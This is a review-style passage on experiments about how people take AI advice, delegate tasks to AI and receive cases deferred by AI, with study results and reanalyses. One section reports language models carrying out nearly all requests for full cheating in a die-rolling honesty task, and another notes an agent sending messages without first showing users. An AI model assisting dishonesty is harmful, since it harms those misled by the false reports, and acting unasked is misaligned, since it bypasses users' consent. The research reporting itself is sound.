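Comparing participants with a rational decision-maker is fair only if they had enough information to act like one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people make decisions with AI. Only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition.

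An imaginary experiment on booking flights illustrates the problem. Participants see the details of 20 flights, along with an AI's prediction of whether each will be delayed and its confidence. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time. They start with $10 and lose $0.50 whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down one that is on time. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

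Hullman and colleagues object that nobody told the participants how often flights are delayed or what the AI's "confidence" referred to. Even a perfectly rational participant would have had to guess, and participants may have guessed differently. The experimenters could fix this by showing the probability that each prediction is correct.

Payoffs also affect which decision is best. In another version, booking a punctual flight earns $0.50 and booking a delayed one costs $1, while turning down a punctual flight costs $0.50 and turning down a delayed one earns $0.80. A participant should then refuse any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. If the AI predicts with 60% confidence that a flight will be on time, the chance of delay is 40%, so the participant should turn it down even though the AI is probably right. Researchers who counted only agreement with correct predictions would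 often record this refusal as underreliance.

Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers tell participants what their options are, how they will be scored and how likely each outcome is, and then judge them by that same scoring rule. This standard applies to claims that people reason badly. A hospital that only wants to know how often its doctors accept wrong readings can use the conditional rates, whether or not the doctors could have known better.

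### Explanations

In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow the AI's advice in general, whether it was right or wrong. Researchers have often hoped that explanations would instead help people tell right advice from wrong. To do that, explanations would have to raise either the rate at which people follow right advice or the rate at which they reject wrong advice, without lowering the other.

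*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list important features with explanations that show example cases. When only the AI was right, people who saw examples switched to its answer more often than people who saw features alone, by 0.3% to 32.9% (99% confidence interval). But they kept their own right answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% confidence interval). Both intervals are wide, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

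*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave 240 participants AI advice about used-car prices. Explanations increased appropriate reliance (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. Participants overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). The effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong.

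Results across the field are similarly mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counted 7 studies in which explanations or other interventions improved appropriate reliance, 5 in which they made it worse and 6 with no clear effect.

### Changing the order

Another design has people make their own judgment before they see the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others saw it only after making their own. The two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the experiment and found that people who answered first followed the AI at closer to the best rate, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

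Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared the two orders in medicine, along with an arrangement in which doctors never see the AI's answer. If the AI agrees with the first doctor, that answer is final. If it disagrees, a second doctor gives an independent opinion, which decides the case. Cabitza and colleagues call this displacement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in their four studies:

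| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| AI-first | 84 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| AI-follow | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| Displacement | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

In tests of both orders, doctors did better when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In the ECG study the AI was much more accurate than the doctors, so any tendency to defend a first answer would have hurt their accuracy. Answering first may be more useful when people are at least as accurate as the AI.

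Neither comparison cleanly isolates the effect of order, however. In the MRI study the same 14 radiologists used both orders, but on different halves of the 240 scans, and one half may have been easier. In the ECG study 44 participants were split at random between the orders, but the gap is suspiciously large, and the AI-first group may have been more skilled to begin with. If the doctors' errors were independent of the AI's, a group that scored 54% alone would have to pick the correct answer in about 91% of its disagreements with the AI to reach 82%.

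Displacement came out ahead in three of the four studies, although its lead over AI-follow on X-rays was not significant. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing pairs of doctors at random from the recorded first answers, so no doctors worked this way. Displacement also uses more labour than an AI-first system. On the MRI scans, the first doctor and the AI agreed 68% of the time, so 100 scans would need about 132 human readings. A fairer test would measure what a second human opinion adds without the AI.

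A formula explains why displacement did badly on ECGs. If doctors have accuracy H, the AI has accuracy A and all errors are independent, its expected accuracy is:

HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

The first term covers cases in which the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements, which are resolved correctly only if the second doctor is right, with probability H. On ECGs H was just 54%, little better than chance. For MRI the formula predicts 87%, which matches the simulation. It predicts 89% for endoscopy, where the simulation gave 85%. This gap would be expected if the doctors and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same endoscopy cases. The lead over the AI in that study is also uncertain, because Cabitza and colleagues variously give the AI's accuracy as 80%, 82% and 84%.

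### Decisions with no correct answer

Some decisions have no correct answer to score advice against. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, had 21 people build an investment portfolio with two kinds of AI assistant. One recommended funds, and the other asked people to write down their reasoning, then commented on it. The commenting assistant fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, while the recommending one took less effort and offered more new ideas. Participants split evenly on which they preferred. With so few people, the difference in outcomes is only suggestive.

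Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger field experiment in the admissions office of a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, they tested whether an applicant's chances depend on which score an admissions officer sees. Deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models that were about equally good at predicting past admissions. They trained one on data from a single earlier year and the other on data from two. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned which model it came from.

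The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on courts and similarly conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

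Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants in question got in, so even a one-point effect would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Most of these applicants also had middling scores and little prospect of admission either way. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the researchers again found no overall effect.

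Officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored modest differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations for the result. It also cannot show what would happen without a score, because every application had one. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, so officers might respond more to an explicit recommendation to admit or reject.

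### How many errors to plant

When researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, they also influence which interventions appear to work. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the AI in three quarters of all disagreements instead of half, without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In the 100-question example, its effect depends entirely on the mix of cases:

| Only the AI right | Only the person right | Score without the explanation | Score with it |
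|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | 70 | 75 |
| 22 | 22 | 70 | 70 |
| 12 | 32 | 70 | 65 |

The same explanation can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on the mix of good and bad advice in the experiment, even when people respond to it in the same way. An overall score is therefore weak evidence about an intervention unless researchers also report that mix and how often people follow each kind of advice.

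Planting many errors is useful because otherwise few questions test whether people keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it. In the original example, only 12 questions in 100 do. A participant who sees 20 questions would get two or three of these, and might get none if the AI were more accurate.

But people who see a wrong recommendation every few minutes may stay alert in a way that a radiologist does not after weeks without one. Assigning errors at random also puts some of them on easy cases, where people can spot them, whereas a real model may fail mostly on cases that people find hard too. Participants' expertise can also differ, since 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used novices.

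A hospital could predict how its doctors would perform by combining the published rates at which doctors follow right and wrong advice with its own counts of each kind of disagreement. The prediction would be reliable only if those rates stayed the same when errors were much rarer than in the experiment.

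## Delegation experiments in which people choose whether to hand over a task

In the basic delegation experiment, participants decide whether to hand a case to the AI before they know what it will answer, so they have to judge how likely they and the AI each are to get it right. People who receive advice can see the AI's answer before deciding whether to reject it.

### Variants of the design

Some experiments let people delegate case by case, while others make them delegate everything or nothing. A radiologist with 100 X-rays to read might hand over 30 in the first design, but would have to keep or hand over all 100 in the second. The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion used the all-or-nothing design. It shows which party people prefer, but it cannot produce synergy, because one party does all the work.

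Researchers also decide whether people see the AI's answer before they choose whether to delegate. If they do, delegating means adopting an answer they have already read, which is close to taking advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) study two separate decisions in the same people: whether to let the AI answer without seeing its answer first, and whether to adopt a suggestion they can see. Other researchers have compared delegation with advice in bargaining.

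In another variant, people can veto the AI's actions after they delegate. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor (4.65 on a five-point scale), and they trusted it less on this task (3.10). Some were unhappy that it had acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. A veto probably makes people more willing to delegate because they can still stop a mistake, so delegation rates with and without one are hard to compare.

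In newer experiments, researchers study which of several agents people choose or what instructions they write for an agent. Some of these experiments require everyone to delegate.

### How often people delegate and how well

The share of cases that people hand over is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of whether they hand over the right ones. Suppose a person gets 90% of one set of 50 cases right and the AI gets 70%, while on a second set of 50 the person gets 50% right and the AI gets 90%. Handing over either set means delegating half the cases, but overall accuracy is 90% if the person hands over the second set and 60% if they hand over the first.

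| Cases handed over | Number | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| The 50 that suit the person | 50 | 60 |
| Half of all cases, at random | 50 | 75 |
| The 50 that suit the AI | 50 | 90 |
| All | 100 | 80 |

Someone who delegates half the cases can score from 60 to 90. Handing over a case that suits the AI adds 0.4 to the expected score, and handing over one that suits the person subtracts 0.2. If a person hands over 50 cases, at least 34 of them must suit the AI for the pair to beat the AI alone.

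To measure how well people delegate, researchers need to know how the person and the AI would each have done on every case. They can run the AI on all of them, but they do not see how a person would have answered the cases they delegated. One solution is to have a separate group answer every case without the AI. Another is to have people answer each case before they decide whether to delegate it. This gives an answer from the same person, but people who have already done the work may be less willing to hand it over.

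### Which photographs people hand over

The finding that people misjudge which cases to delegate comes from experiments that Fügener, Grahl and colleagues reported in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). Their working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), which they later extended, describes the experiments in detail.

Online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing one of ten labels for each, and earned five cents per correct answer. One group of 149 people worked alone. Another group of 154 could press a button to pass a photograph to an image classifier. They knew the classifier's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned five cents for each delegated photograph it classified correctly.

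People alone classified 71.7% of the photographs correctly, people with the button 74.0% and the AI alone 77.0%. Augmentation was therefore about 2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12), and synergy was −3 points. The AI and the people did have different strengths that could be combined, because accuracy reached 87.0% in a simulation of the reverse arrangement, in which the AI passed photographs it was uncertain about to people.

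If every photograph had gone to whichever party would classify it correctly, the score would have been 89.9%. People could have reached this by handing over exactly the 28% of photographs they would have got wrong. If people knew their own mistakes in advance, the average delegation rate for a photograph that only 20% of them can classify would be 80%. According to the researchers' fitted line, the actual rate was about 18% for such photographs and 19% for those that 60% of people got right. People chose better on easier photographs, where the delegation rate fell from about 18% to 2% as the share of people who could classify them rose from 70% to 100%.

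This may be because people don't know a good rule for delegating, don't want to use the AI, or misjudge their own ability. Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group chose freely whether to delegate, another was taught to delegate unless they were at the highest level of certainty, and for a third the software applied that rule automatically.

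| Condition | Photographs handed over | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule applied automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Delegation more than doubled, but accuracy rose only to about the level of the AI alone. People who learned the rule handed over more than the ideal 28% of photographs, so their remaining problem was choosing which ones to hand over. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what they know.

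People's certainty partly predicted their accuracy. Of the photographs they kept, people in the free-choice group correctly classified 87% when they felt most certain and 43% when they felt least certain. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could classify, average certainty barely changed with difficulty.

The researchers also conclude that aversion to the AI cannot explain the poor results, since people readily followed the rule. Aversion would be unlikely to disappear after a short explanation, but reluctance may still have kept delegation low when nobody suggested a rule.

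A later experiment with 289 people suggests the same. These participants were much less accurate, averaging only 53.4%, even though they could delegate to the same AI. Giving it every photograph would have raised their scores by more than 20 points and saved most of an hour's work, yet they handed over just 12%. About half of them delegated no more than one photograph in a hundred. Perhaps they thought the researchers were paying them to classify the photographs themselves. Showing them the correct answer and the AI's answer after each photograph did not detectably change how often they delegated.

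*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, cites a finding by Pinski and colleagues that people who know more about AI make delegation decisions that better match their own assessments.

 that helps only if the assessments are right, and Fügener's participants already delegated in line with theirs. The same review, *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, notes that effective delegation has to account for people's uncertainty and biases as well as the AI's abilities.

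Better information about the AI may help too. In *Enhancing AI Use*, people classified each photograph themselves and then decided whether to delegate it. Some saw how certain the AI was before they decided, some saw afterwards whether it had been right, and some saw both. The supplement to *Enhancing AI Use* reports 56,000 decisions, from which these averages follow:

| Information shown | Photographs handed over | Decisions counted as effective delegation |
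|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| Whether the AI was right, afterwards | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| The AI's certainty, beforehand | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Both | 29.2% | 9.6% |

The joint performance of people and AI improved only when people saw both the AI's certainty and the outcome. The researchers argue that people form an expectation about each photograph from the AI's certainty and then check it against the outcome. In line with this, the extra benefit of showing both was clear only in the second half of the session.

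The table also shows why experiments need separate measures of how often people delegate and how well they choose what to delegate. If only photographs that people handed over can count as effective delegation, about a third of the handovers were effective in every condition. On that assumption, the information led people to delegate more without making each handover more likely to help. The participants also did not pick worse cases as they delegated more, although that might have been expected.

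### How beliefs about the AI change

To delegate well, people also need to know how good the AI is, which is harder when one assistant does many different things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

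Participants chose whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right. Part of their pay depended on performance.

Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks. Those who ended a task with a 10-point higher estimate began the next one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants did not know how the researchers had set the accuracy levels and might reasonably expect an assistant that does badly at grammar to be worse at planning travel.

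Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but by too little. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a belief should change in response to new evidence. They first asked participants what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, and used the replies to work out how firmly each person held their starting belief. They expressed this firmness as a number of imaginary past observations, n. After the t-th answer, the estimate should change by:

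(outcome − current estimate) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. If the AI gets the first question right, the estimate should rise by (1 − 0.6) / (9 + 1), or 4 percentage points. Participants moved about half as far as they should have under the formula (0.52 of the step, standard error 0.06). Some of this shortfall may be statistical, because careless replies to the hypothetical questions would also make people appear to respond less.

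Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Holding the other belief constant, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and 10 points more self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. Biswas and colleagues describe beliefs about the AI as the main influence, but the two effects are too similar in size to establish that. Both effects are also weak, given that participants were supposed to choose whichever was more accurate, themselves or the AI. Someone who thought the AI was right 90% of the time had only about 2.6 times the odds of delegating of someone who thought it was right 40% of the time.

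These results do more to explain how often people delegate than how well they choose what to delegate. The researchers placed the AI's errors at random within each task, so participants could not tell which questions it would get wrong. They could only compare its general accuracy with their own chances on each question.

The grammar task also shows a difference between delegation and advice. Participants had to say whether a sentence was correct, so an assistant that is right 30% of the time is wrong 70% of the time. Someone who saw its answers as advice could score 70% by always answering the opposite, but the assistant is no help to someone who can only delegate or decline.

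### Choosing an agent and telling it what you want

An agent's success in acting for someone may depend on whether it has accurate information about that person's preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. They compared having people describe their preferences in writing with having them show past choices.

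The study had 296 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 267 of them. Participants first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, typically between a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave the instructions to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and the 13 choices to another. Finally, participants made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the agents. A participant's bonus could depend on their own choices or on either agent's, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

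The agent given past choices matched 74% of participants' new choices, compared with 71% for the agent given written instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the person. Two well-chosen past choices were enough for an agent to do as well as the one given written instructions. The written instructions seem to have fallen short mainly because of how participants wrote them. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent that saw only those instructions matched 73%.

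Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that matched more of their choices, which is not clearly better than guessing (p = 0.13). Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistake was in their expectations. People in the photograph experiments likewise delegated consistently but based on poor judgements.

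The test was hard, though, because the agents differed by only 3 percentage points on average, and with 13 questions a single match is worth almost 8. For many participants, which agent counted as "better" must have depended on one or two lotteries, so someone who correctly sensed which agent understood them better could still have picked the one that counted as worse. Participants also couldn't keep the decision for themselves, so the experiment measures how they choose between agents, not whether they would delegate at all.

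### How instructions affect honesty

The way people instruct an AI can also change what they ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which people roll a die ten times and report the results. They earn one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they can earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports in one of three ways:

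- **Rules.** People specified which number the machine should report for each possible roll. About 75% were honest.
- **Training examples.** People chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from. One set was honest, one cheated sometimes and one always reported a six. About 50% chose honestly.
- **Goals.** People set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 15% were honest.

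Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cheat when they do not have to state the lie explicitly, as when they turn a dial towards profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it.

The percentages are not fully comparable because the methods offered different numbers of honest and dishonest options. The dial had seven settings, so if only the "accuracy" end counted as honest, someone who set it at random would appear honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported die rolls.

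Participants in this experiment could not choose whether to delegate. In a second experiment, 801 people either reported the rolls themselves or, in the delegation conditions, could choose to hand them to the machine. About half delegated whichever method they had, and honesty among those who delegated was almost the same as in the first experiment. The delegation rate alone would therefore not have shown how much the method mattered. People who chose to delegate might differ from those who did not, so the first experiment is better evidence that the method itself affects honesty.

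Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask the AI to cheat more than the human. Three of the four language models carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth carried out 79%. Human agents often refused, even though refusing lost them money. In a similar experiment on reporting taxable income, the models complied less often, but still more often than people did.

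The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more or fewer such requests. The dial and training-example results depend less on the model because they measure what people asked for.

### Intentions, paid choices and logged behaviour

Some delegation research uses surveys, such as *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), that ask people what they would be willing to hand over. Surveys are inexpensive, cover activities that are hard to bring into a laboratory, and can reveal concerns other than accuracy. The same paper cites research in which people who published text ghostwritten by AI felt less ownership of it. But survey respondents lose nothing if their answers are wrong, and *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) cautions that stated preferences may not match what people do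 when they have to decide in real time.

In the experiments with photographs, lotteries and dice, participants' choices affected their pay, which gave them a reason to choose carefully, but only within the options and stakes that the researchers set. What people choose when a photograph is worth a few cents is a poor guide to what a doctor would do when a patient's health is at risk.

Logs of people's actual work could show what they hand over, how they check it and when they take it back. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose recording each task as a *delegation trace* with three parts:

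- **Scope** is how much of the task the person gives to the AI, and how important that part is.
- **Oversight** is the checking they do afterwards.
- **Recovery** is whether they notice a problem and take back control.

Suppose a student answering questions about a recorded lecture asks an AI to draft an answer, replays one passage to check it, finds two steps in the wrong order and rewrites that part. An ordinary delegation experiment would record only that the student used the AI, while a trace of the student's actions would also include the check and the correction. Chiatti and colleagues argue that delegation, checking and correction need to be considered together, because someone who delegates a lot but quickly corrects mistakes may be overseeing the AI better than someone who delegates little and checks nothing.

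They have not yet built or tested this system. Their own data come from 56 students who each watched seven short videos and were shown supposedly AI-generated answers to questions about them, which the students believed were real AI output. After each answer, the students rated their trust and said what they would do with a similar video in future. They said they would use the AI but verify its output in 59% of cases, reject its help in 29% and delegate fully in 12%. These choices had no consequences, so they measure only intended delegation.

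Even so, the answers show why trust ratings are a poor substitute for recording whether people delegate. When students gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they still preferred to verify the output or do without the AI 79% of the time. They chose full delegation in 42% of answers at the highest rating and 12% at the rating just below it. The questionnaire can't establish whether students would actually have checked the output, since checking takes more time than selecting that answer.

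A log would settle that, but it would not be enough to judge whether someone delegated well. A student who accepts an AI's draft unchecked may be careless, or may know that the AI is reliable on that kind of question. To tell which, researchers would also need to know how accurately the student and the AI each answer the same questions alone.

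## Escalation experiments in which the AI leaves a case to a person

People are poor at choosing which cases to hand to an AI, so researchers have also tried letting the AI choose which cases to hand to people. This worked much better in the photograph task that Fügener and colleagues used, but the result came from a simulation. Such simulations usually rest on the assumption that people answer a case the same way whether or not an AI has passed it to them, and several experiments have now tested this. In all of them, the AI leaves a case to a person before anyone has acted on it, unlike an AI agent that stops halfway through a task.

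### How the AI picks the cases

In selective prediction, also called deferral, the AI withholds its answer on some cases and leaves them to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a simple version to sort wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. The cameras take a picture whenever something moves nearby, but heat or wind often sets them off, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal.

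The AI gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an animal. If the score falls between two thresholds, the picture goes to a person. Otherwise the AI's answer is final. To set the thresholds, the researchers need pictures for which they know the correct answer, the AI's score and a person's answer. They try many pairs of thresholds and calculate how accurate the combined system would have been with each, using the person's recorded answer when the score is between the thresholds and the AI's answer when it isn't. They then choose the pair that gives the highest accuracy while keeping the share of pictures sent to people below a limit.

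How much accuracy this adds depends only on the cases that the AI passes on:

gain over the AI alone = share of cases passed on × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

Suppose the AI is right on 95% of 80 cases and on 50% of another 20. Alone, it gets 76 + 10 = 86 cases right. If it leaves those 20 to people who get 60% of them right, the total rises to 76 + 12 = 88.

| Who answers the 20 hard cases | Accuracy on them | Total score |
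|---|---|---|
| The AI | 50% | 86 |
| People | 60% | 88 |
| People, if the handoff makes them less accurate | 50% | 86 |
| People, if it makes them much less accurate | 40% | 84 |

The formula does not include people's accuracy on a typical case. That accuracy can be misleading, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too.

Bondi and colleagues chose thresholds that sent about 1% of pictures to people. The AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it passed on. Even if people had classified all of those correctly, overall accuracy would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points. The larger benefit was in labour, as the researchers estimated that people would need to look at about 1,000 pictures a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302.

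The limit on how many cases people receive can also affect how well they do. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites research on mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of positive cases they detect, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. A 12-point fall in accuracy would more than erase people's 10-point advantage on the hard cases in the example. Most methods for setting thresholds treat people's accuracy as fixed, however many cases they have already seen.

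### Testing whether people behave the same

Researchers often evaluate these systems without asking anyone to work with them. They take answers that people gave earlier, without AI, and use them wherever the AI would have abstained. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method assumes people who know the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would have without any AI. They might instead take more care, give up and guess, or treat the abstention as a clue to the answer.

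Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested an AI that left some cases to a person. Their 196 online participants each sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI had been trained on other people's past answers to predict which photographs people tend to get right. It left a photograph to a person when it predicted that the person would do better than it would, rather than whenever it was unsure.

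The researchers divided participants into three groups. The first group knew that the AI had left its photographs to a person. The second received photographs from the same pool but didn't know that an AI had picked them. The third received a random selection of photographs.

People who knew about the AI's role got 84.5% right and those who didn't got 83.7%, compared with 67.1% for people given randomly selected photographs. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from which photographs people received. If the groups were of similar size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of knowing about the AI's role is roughly −3 to +5 points, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

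The combined system scored 80.0%, against 75.8% for the AI alone, a synergy of about 4 points. The AI alone would have scored 60% on the photographs it passed to people. The formula above implies that it passed on about 17% of the photographs (0.17 × 24.5 ≈ 4.2). People were more confident and more satisfied when working on the photographs the AI had selected, again whether or not they knew about the selection. The most likely reason is that these photographs were easier for them.

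### Four messages about a wildlife photograph

Bondi and colleagues studied harder pictures and found that the message did matter. They showed 198 online participants 80 pictures that the AI had left to a person and asked whether each contained an animal. Each participant saw 20 pictures with each of four messages, paired at random. The researchers chose the pictures so that the AI's own answer was right on exactly half.

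| What participants saw with the picture | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages that the researchers report for pairs of conditions. Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, and showing them its prediction reduced it. The 3.5-point difference between the first two rows is statistically clear, but small enough that Hemmer and colleagues could have missed a similar effect.

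The predictions did harm because people and the AI tended to get the same pictures wrong. Without a prediction, participants got about 66% right on pictures that the AI had classified correctly and about 51% on the others. Right predictions could therefore correct only about a third of answers, while wrong ones could make about half of them wrong. Right predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7. The two kinds were about equally persuasive, changing roughly 15% and 17% of the answers they could have changed. As in many advice experiments, participants couldn't tell which predictions to follow.

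The choice of pictures probably exaggerates this harm. The AI was right on exactly half of them, so its predictions carried no useful information overall. It was right on 57.7% of all the pictures that the system would actually pass to a person. If right and wrong predictions each had the same effect there as in the experiment, the harm from showing them would be about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

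Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when told that the AI had deferred, because they inferred that the picture was difficult. This is plausible, but the researchers did not report how long people spent on each picture. The benefit might also fade in practice. Only half the pictures in the experiment carried the message, so it made them stand out. A reviewer for a real system of this kind would see only deferred pictures, and the message would soon become routine.

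### Withholding one diagnosis among several

Jabbour and colleagues studied a more complicated kind of abstention. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure (severe difficulty breathing). The cause may be pneumonia, heart failure, the chronic lung disease COPD, or any combination. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and then chose treatments.

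Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI's predictions and 134 to see a version that showed most predictions but sometimes abstained. A clinician using this version might see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD, and the message "the model defers to you" in place of a pneumonia score. The clinician made the final decision on every condition, so the experiment combines an advice design with escalation.

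The researchers selected 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold, of which only about 10% were right. The main results cover just these 28 questions:

| | No AI | AI's mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated although the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated although the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

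When the predictions were withheld, clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. They gave unnecessary treatments about as often as they had without AI. Overall accuracy held up fairly well. Diagnoses were nearly as accurate as without AI, and the fall in correct treatment decisions from 62% to 55% was not significant. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this increase was not significant either.

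The order of the cases makes the increase hard to interpret. The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may have missed more treatments later because they were tired or in a hurry. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in the group that saw every prediction, as would be expected if something other than the abstentions was responsible. However, the rate barely changed among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before (from 35% to 37%), while it rose from 30% to 43% among the others. Tiredness alone should have affected both groups. But the experienced group had only 78 people, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was more than chance. A further group that worked on all nine cases without AI would have shown whether the order explained the increase.

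The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. In that comparison, hiding wrong predictions reduced unnecessary treatments from 55% to 41% and left missed treatments almost unchanged.

Even this benefit depends on an abstention rule that no hospital could have, because Jabbour and colleagues used the correct answers to choose which predictions to withhold. They did this to study how clinicians react to abstentions without the complication of an unreliable rule. But if a system could identify yes/no predictions that are wrong 90% of the time, its designers could reverse them and be right 90% of the time. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tests methods of this kind on intensive-care data. The predictions a real system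 withholds will be closer to 50% right, as they were with the wildlife photographs, so hiding them will prevent fewer errors and lose more good advice.

### Why the message helped in one study and not the other

The experiments differed in how much the AI withheld. When it deferred on a wildlife photograph, participants who did not see its prediction had no other output from it to consider, but the clinicians still saw its predictions for the other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the conditions on the screen came to mind more easily and seemed more likely to be the cause. For example, if the AI gives heart failure a high score, the clinician may think that is enough to explain why the patient cannot breathe and not look hard for pneumonia as well.

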